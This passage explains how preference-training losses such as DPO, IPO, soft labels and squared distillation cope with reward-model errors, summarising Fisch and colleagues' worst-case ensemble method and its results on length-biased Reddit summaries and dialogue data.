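Hard labels do the most damage when the reward model is wrong by a small margin, which is probably the most common kind of mistake, while the squared loss does the most damage when the margin is large. Soft labels limit the damage in both cases.

With β = 0.1, training with either soft labels or the squared loss stops at a target of h = −2 after the small error and h = −50 after the large one. Doubling β halves these targets, so a larger β limits the final error, but it also limits everything the policy learns from correct pairs. With a hard label, training has no stopping point at any value of β if the pair has only one label.

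Random mistakes partly cancel across similar pairs, but systematic mistakes do not. In one of Aouad and colleagues' tests, 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and the peak gold score still grew with more data in much the same way. In Sun and colleagues' runs with a learned reward model, losses using KL and squared distances did about equally poorly. The choice between these losses seems to matter little when the reward model itself is the main problem.

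### Training against several reward models

A single reward model's scores don't reveal its systematic errors, but several models with different errors may score the same pair differently. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose choosing the policy with the largest worst-case improvement over the reference across a set of reward models. If one model scores A one point higher than B and another scores B 0.2 points higher than A, any change to the odds is harmful according to one of them, so the policy should stay at the reference.

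The loss used in practice is simpler. For each batch, the squared distillation loss fits the policy to whichever reward model is closest to the policy's current implicit reward. A second term, γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π), penalises the policy for making the reference's responses unlikely. If the training pairs come from the reference, this term acts like a supervised loss on both responses, so it also counteracts the fall in their likelihood.

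Fisch and colleagues tested this on Reddit summaries with deliberately biased preferences. They relabelled the data with an oracle reward model, then selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. For each set, they trained five reward models on subsets with different length preferences. The oracle, which tends to prefer longer summaries, also judged the final policies.

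When the longer summary won half the time or less, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. In the sets that favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. When the longer summary won more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. DPO with the KL term but no reward model did no better than the distillation methods, so the term alone does not explain the gains.

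Fisch and colleagues knew that the bias concerned length and built the ensemble's five reward models to differ in it. Developers may not know the bias in advance. Disagreement among reward models cannot reveal an error they all share, and the ensemble brought no gain when its members were instead checkpoints from a single reward model's training run.

On dialogue data without an added bias, the ensemble policy improved only slightly on DPO. It beat the supervised model in 65.8% of comparisons, and DPO did so in 64.2%. In direct comparisons, a judge chose the ensemble's answer 49.7% of the time and DPO's 46.9%.
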